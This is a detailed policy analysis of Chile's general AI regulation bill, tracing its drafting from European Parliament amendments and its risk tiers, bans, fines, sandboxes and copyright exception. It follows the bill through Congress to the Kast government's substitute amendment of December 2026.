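UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, attended the event on 2 May and praised Chile for accepting recommendations on personal data, stronger laws, diversity among the people who design algorithms, and infrastructure. UNESCO headlined its release "Chile introduces AI bill following UNESCO's recommendations". The headline was premature, since the bill reached the Chamber five days later. It also overstated UNESCO's role, because the Readiness Assessment had not proposed the four risk levels described in the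 release. Azoulay's presence gave the government international endorsement for a text that its officials had already prepared.

The Message reached the Chamber on 7 May and was stamped at 17:59. It is addressed to the deputies but twice refers to "this Honourable Senate", which may be left over from a plan to introduce the bill there, or may just be a mistake. The next day the Chamber asked the Supreme Court for its opinion, as the Constitution requires for bills that affect the powers of the courts. The Court's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (Corte Suprema, 2024) is dated 21 June.

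Etcheverry explained the bill to the public by saying that an algorithm meant to influence emotions is not the same as one that recommends music. She presented the text as a balance between protection and innovation, and stressed that companies would face administrative penalties that they could appeal in court. The deputies' motion, by contrast, had threatened prison. She also argued for staying close to foreign rules on trade grounds, saying the bill would fit well with the laws of the countries with which Chile trades technology. Her slides of 31 May list "regulatory interoperability" first among the challenges ahead.

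### The ministry's three discussion groups

A ministry presentation from June 2025, *Proyecto de Ley que regula el uso de Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, says the bill took into account the views of three more ministry-led groups, one with parliamentary advisers, one with Senate experts and one with industry. This could give the impression that these groups helped write the original text.

The three groups almost certainly met after the bill's introduction. The same presentation lists the expert and industry groups under "next steps", in the present tense, and gives the experts the task of analysing the bill. Neither the Message nor Etcheverry's slides of May 2024 mentions any of the three, although both list the consultations behind the bill and the government had good reason to include as many as it could. The groups may have influenced later amendments, but they are not evidence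 of how the ministry drafted the text of May 2024. The expert group is also easy to confuse with the Senate's working group of 2023, which met before the bill was introduced.

Some companies had spoken to ministry officials earlier, in a smaller setting. Before the bill appeared, Álvarez and Mena held four online discussions with 20 people, including the ministry's adviser on AI and executives from Siemens, Santander and the airline SKY. They interviewed five more, including Amazon's head of AI policy and the head of the ministry's public policy division. Participants worried that strict rules would hold the technology back, and disagreed about whether Chile needed binding rules or only ethical principles. Álvarez and Mena called for updating the data protection law before regulating AI. They later compared the participants' concerns with the bill and found that it covered most of them. Many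 of the same concerns had come up in the UNESCO sessions, so the overlap does not show that business changed the draft.

### The merger

Congress now had two general AI bills and combined them within three months. The exact date is unclear, but Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2024), updated on 1 August, already lists Boletines 16821-19 and 15869-19 as merged. In Chile, Congress handles merged bills as one file and works towards a single text.

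Aedo, Lagomarsino, Olivera and Oyarzo, who had all signed the earlier bill, were among the thirteen members of the committee examining the government's bill, and Aedo chaired the committee. The government's text still became the basis for the debate. Like the deputies' motion, it divided AI by risk, but it did not create a National AI Commission or require a certificate for every system.

On 10 July the government renewed the bill's "simple" urgency, the lowest of the three grades. By 1 August the committee had not issued a report, and the merged bill was not on the agenda for its next meetings.

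## The choices written into the bill, and how they have fared

The government's text had 31 permanent articles and four transitional ones. It covered companies and public bodies that supplied or used AI in Chile, and foreign ones if their systems' output was used there. It exempted defence systems, research and testing before a product reached the market, and open-source components unless they were sold as part of a high-risk system.

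### A European model, partly from a superseded draft

The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia chose the European risk levels for the bill's basic design, though the government could have followed the American model of voluntary commitments or the Chinese model of rules for particular uses. In the Message, the ministry cited a "consensus" among other countries in favour of regulating by risk, but of these three models, only the EU's had such levels. Etcheverry gave a better reason, that Chile should stay close to the laws of its trading partners.

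Article 3 repeats almost word for word the definition of AI that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in November 2023: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The government wanted a definition broad enough to fit later uses. It seems to have updated the article but not the explanatory Message, which still refers to objectives "defined by human beings", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023.

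Much of the rest came from a draft of the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a long list of amendments as its position for negotiations with the EU's governments. The negotiators later dropped or softened many of them, and Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, two months before Boric sent his bill. Where the final text differs from the amendments, Chile's bill usually matches the amendments.

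| | Parliament's amendments, June 2023 | Final EU Act, 2024 | Chile's bill, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | No mention of inference | Close to the OECD's of 2023 | The OECD's of 2023 |
| General principles for all AI | In an article | In the preamble only | In article 4 |
| Definition of "significant risk" | Yes | No | Yes, nearly identical |
| Ban on inferring emotions | Policing, borders, work, education | Work and education | Criminal justice, borders, work, education |
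| Time limit after a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours |

Parliament's amendments are also the likely source of most of the principles that the bill shares with the 2024 update. Six of the eight principles in article 4 correspond to Parliament's six, in the same order and often in the same words. The drafters added accountability and consumer protection. They also required companies to observe the principles, whereas Parliament had asked for their "best efforts". But article 24, which lists the infringements, sets no fine for ignoring the principles.

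The European Parliament's text gave companies 72 hours to notify the authorities of a serious incident. In article 13 of the Chilean bill, the drafters kept the 72 hours but applied them to warning the people affected. Under that article, anyone who identifies an incident "may" report it to the Data Protection Agency, which informs the company. So companies did not have to report their own incidents to the Agency.

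The ministry probably began drafting when the amendments were the latest public version and later updated only parts of its text. This weakens the trade argument, because companies that sell in Europe have to meet the final Act.

Both European versions had rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The final Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, as Amunátegui and colleagues explain. Chile's bill had no such rules. Its closest provision required suppliers of pre-trained models to help a customer switch off or withdraw a high-risk system that broke the law. The omission is defensible, because Chile has little influence over how foreign laboratories train their models. But it left a Chilean company that builds on such a model responsible for training data it cannot inspect.

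In their December 2025 critique, Amunátegui and colleagues rejected the whole design. They compared a general AI law to a "framework law of electricity". They argued that a chatbot raises questions of consumer law in customer service and of medical liability in surgery, and that each sector's regulators should handle them. They would drop the risk levels, fill gaps in existing laws and set common technical standards for building models. The law would presume that a company certified under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 had taken due care, and the courts would decide claims for damages.

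The bill also classified *uses*, so it could have put the two chatbots at different levels, which weakens the chatbot example. Their point about overlapping regulators is stronger, because a bank would have answered to both its financial supervisor and the Data Protection Agency for the same system. But relying on lawsuits has a drawback. As the three academics themselves explain, digital harms are often small and spread across many people, so few victims have a reason to sue.

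The government had heard similar doubts before it introduced the bill. The Senate's 2023 working group organised its discussions partly around the European risk levels, but it also discussed regulating harms instead. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the Senate committee that convened the group held that Chile was not ready for a framework law. In the Message, Boric cites the group's work but not the committee's view.

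### Bans in the law, the high-risk list in a regulation

Article 6 listed seven kinds of prohibited system:

- subliminal manipulation that harms people's health;
- exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
- biometric categorisation based on sensitive data;
- generic social scoring;
- real-time biometric identification in public places;
- indiscriminate collection of facial images to build databases;
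- inferring emotions in criminal justice, border control, workplaces and schools.

The European Parliament had wanted to ban real-time biometric identification in public without exceptions. The Chilean bill exempts police and prosecutors working on any crime above the pettiest category, and it does not require a court order, which even the deputies' motion had done. This exemption is so wide that the ban applies mainly to private users.

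Another part of the article banned too much. It prohibited systems that "are harmful and/or affect" people's honour, integrity or free sexual development. Taken literally, the "or" bans any harmful AI system. Amazon and other witnesses told the Chamber committee that the unacceptable and high-risk categories were too broad.

The drafters defined high-risk systems in general terms and left the list of them to an implementing regulation. Article 7 covers any system with a significant risk of harming health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment or consumers. Article 8 requires continuous risk management, data governance, technical documentation, event logs, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Science Ministry would issue the list after a proposal from an advisory council, which would have to update it at least every two years.

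The alternative was to list the uses in the law itself, as the deputies had done with their eleven uses and the EU did in an annex. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia said it preferred broad standards because the technology changes quickly. Listing the uses in a regulation would let the Science Ministry add one without waiting for Congress. But companies would not know from the law alone whether the strict duties applied to them, and a later government could shorten the list by decree.

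Etcheverry had said that each company would classify its own systems. No article states this, but it follows from the lack of an approval procedure. The ministry still maintained in 2025 that the bill required no prior authorisation, only compliance that the authorities would check afterwards. Amunátegui and colleagues report that experts consulted on the bill in 2024 saw a weakness in this arrangement. Companies without the money to comply might not declare that they use AI, and it was unclear how the regulator would find them.

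The transitional articles made the uncertainty worse. Suppose that the official gazette had published the law on 15 November:

1. On the first working day of January, about seven weeks later, the law takes effect.
2. By 15 May, the government must issue the advisory council's operating rules.
3. By the next 15 November, the ministry must issue the regulation with the high-risk list.

A company that sells software for screening job applicants could therefore spend more than ten months under a law that imposes heavy duties on high-risk systems but has no list of those systems. The company might conclude that the duties did not apply yet, because article 30 ties them to the systems on the list, or it might worry that its product already met the definition in article 7. The length of the gap depends on the month of publication. If the gazette had published the law in early January instead, the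 law would have taken effect a year later, about when the list was due.

The drafters seem to have seen the problem. The second transitional article postpones the rules on applying "the regulation of article 25" until that regulation exists, but article 25 sets the fines and provides for no regulation. The drafters almost certainly meant article 30, and with that correction the clause would have covered the gap.

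Other cross-references are wrong too. Article 19 refers to article 24 for the penalties, which are in article 25, and article 30 refers to article 10 for the limited-risk rules, which are in article 11. These errors look like leftovers from an earlier numbering. It is harder to explain that way why article 5 prohibits putting a banned system on the market or into service, while article 24 sets the fine for putting one into service or using it.

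### An enforcer that did not yet exist

UNESCO's report had recommended an independent, specialised body. The government gave enforcement to the future Data Protection Agency instead, and explained in the Message that every AI system works on data. This avoided setting up a second new agency. But many AI risks, such as a faulty safety component in an industrial machine, have little to do with personal data, and the Agency would have needed staff who understood those as well.

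In May 2024 the Agency existed only in another bill. Congress passed that bill later the same year as Law 21.719, which originally set the new data protection regime to take effect on 1 December 2026. None of the transitional articles delayed the AI law until the Agency was in place. If Congress had passed both laws in 2024, the AI bans would have applied from January 2025, almost two years before the data protection regime took effect.

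Funding was also uncertain. The fourth transitional article charged the first year's extra costs to the Science Ministry's budget and let the Treasury cover any shortfall. It set aside nothing for the Agency. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, one of the complaints the Chamber committee heard was that the bill granted broad new powers without a clear increase in budget.

The advisory council was to have 15 members besides its chair, the science minister. Eight would represent ministries and public agencies. The minister would appoint the other seven: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. None would be paid. The council could advise the ministry on the high-risk list, but it was not the independent body the consultants had in mind. Boric also announced a department for technology and AI within the Science Ministry, though no article of the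 bill creates one.

The Agency could demand information from companies, summon witnesses and impose fines. The amounts below use late October 2026 values of 72,151 pesos per UTM and 985 pesos per dollar, as shown alongside BioBioChile's *La inteligencia artificial no espera a Chile* (2026).

| Infringement | Maximum in UTM | In pesos | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to tell people they are dealing with AI | 5,000 | 361 million | 366,000 |
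| Breaking the high-risk rules in article 8 | 10,000 | 722 million | 732,000 |
| Putting into service or using a banned system | 20,000 | 1.44 billion | 1.46 million |

The bill's maximum fine of 1.46 million dollars could ruin a small Chilean firm but would matter little to a global technology company. The Agency would consider a company's sales when setting a fine, but could not exceed that cap. The final EU Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices.

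Companies could challenge the Agency in a court of appeals within 15 working days. The Chamber had asked the Supreme Court for its opinion on this procedure, and in June 2024 the Court replied that the procedure was broadly consistent with the model it recommends for disputes with the administration. The Court noted that Chile already has about 100 such procedures, each with its own rules, and repeated its preference for specialised courts.

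The court's objections were technical. It thought claimants should be able to choose between courts, instead of having to use the one where they live, and should have a chance to correct a defective claim. It also asked what kind of appeal to the Supreme Court the drafters intended. The judges welcomed the faster summary procedure for the separate right of injured people to sue for damages. They did not comment on the risk levels or the choice of the Agency, so their approval is weak evidence that the law would work.

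### Sandboxes and the copyright exception

Sandboxes have the clearest history of anything in the bill, from the 2021 policy through the 2023 sessions to UNESCO's report. The government turned the idea into a legal procedure in articles 20 and 21. A public body and a company agree on a plan for testing a system for a limited time before its release. The body supervises the test and can suspend it if the company fails to reduce a significant risk. A company that keeps to the plan and follows official guidance in good faith pays no fines, but it remains liable for any damage to others.

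The bill's version of the sandbox offered only protection from fines, which was more modest than the relaxed requirements the consultants had recommended. Because the bill already exempted most research and testing before release, that protection mattered mainly for tests in real conditions. Public bodies could open sandboxes but did not have to, and small firms would get priority in any that opened. The bill is inconsistent about who writes the plan, since under article 3 the public body writes it, while under article 20 the body and the company agree on it. Still, the sandboxes were the least disputed of the main choices, and even Amunátegui and colleagues counted them among the bill's good points.

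Article 31 was more contentious. It would have added an exception to the copyright law letting anyone copy, adapt or distribute lawfully published works, without permission or payment, solely for statistical analysis. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia wrote that this would bring the law into line with how developers train AI systems. The only limit was that the analysis must not be a "covert exploitation" of the works, a phrase the bill does not define. In the EU, rights holders can reserve their works from commercial data mining. Article 31 gave Chilean authors no such option, so a newspaper could not have kept its articles out of a commercial training set.

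Legislators in the Chamber later added copyright violations to the bill's definition of an AI "incident". The dispute then spread to another bill, the government's large economic reform. El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026) reported in July that the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, had promised a third version of an article on AI and intellectual property for the reform, and that members of the Senate's finance committee doubted it belonged there.

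### From the Chamber to the substitute amendment

By December 2025 the Chamber had approved the bill and sent it to the Senate. This version had 18 permanent articles instead of 31 and no advisory council. It kept the four risk levels but described each as a group of uses, where the original had mixed uses and systems. The definition of high risk had narrowed to fundamental rights and no longer mentioned the environment or consumers separately.

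José Antonio Kast, a conservative, succeeded Boric in March 2026. In late August, his government was preparing a substitute amendment to replace the whole text, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). The new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called Boric's bill "incongruous" and objected to its European emphasis on preventing risks and prohibiting uses. The government was looking to the United States and Singapore, which it saw as better at attracting investment and innovation. In *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, Corvalán (2026) reported experts' warnings that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

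Lincolao rejected the idea that Chile had to choose between innovation and safety. In October, Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) quoted her as saying she wanted to enable development and experimentation "at all levels". By then the plan was a more flexible law without risk categories. In early November, Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported that SEGPRES, the President's own advisers and the Finance Ministry had objected to her draft. One dispute was over a tax break that would let technology firms write off their investments at once.

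The Senate committee had been waiting for the amendment but decided to go ahead without it. In November its members voted unanimously to approve the bill in principle, as CNN Chile reported in *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* (2026). Such a vote accepts only the idea of legislating, so it did not commit the senators to the risk levels or anything else in the text. The bill could then go to a vote by the full Senate, and the committee provisionally set 4 December as the deadline for amendments.

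The government filed its substitute amendment that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026), in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*, describe it as a framework law meant to enable the development and use of AI without prior authorisation, with a strong focus on the state. Lincolao said it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". Boric's bill did not require prior authorisation either, but the amendment replaces that bill's own scale of fines with penalties under general and sector laws. Amunátegui and colleagues had recommended a similar approach a year earlier. Congress still has to debate the use of copyrighted works and the tax incentives.
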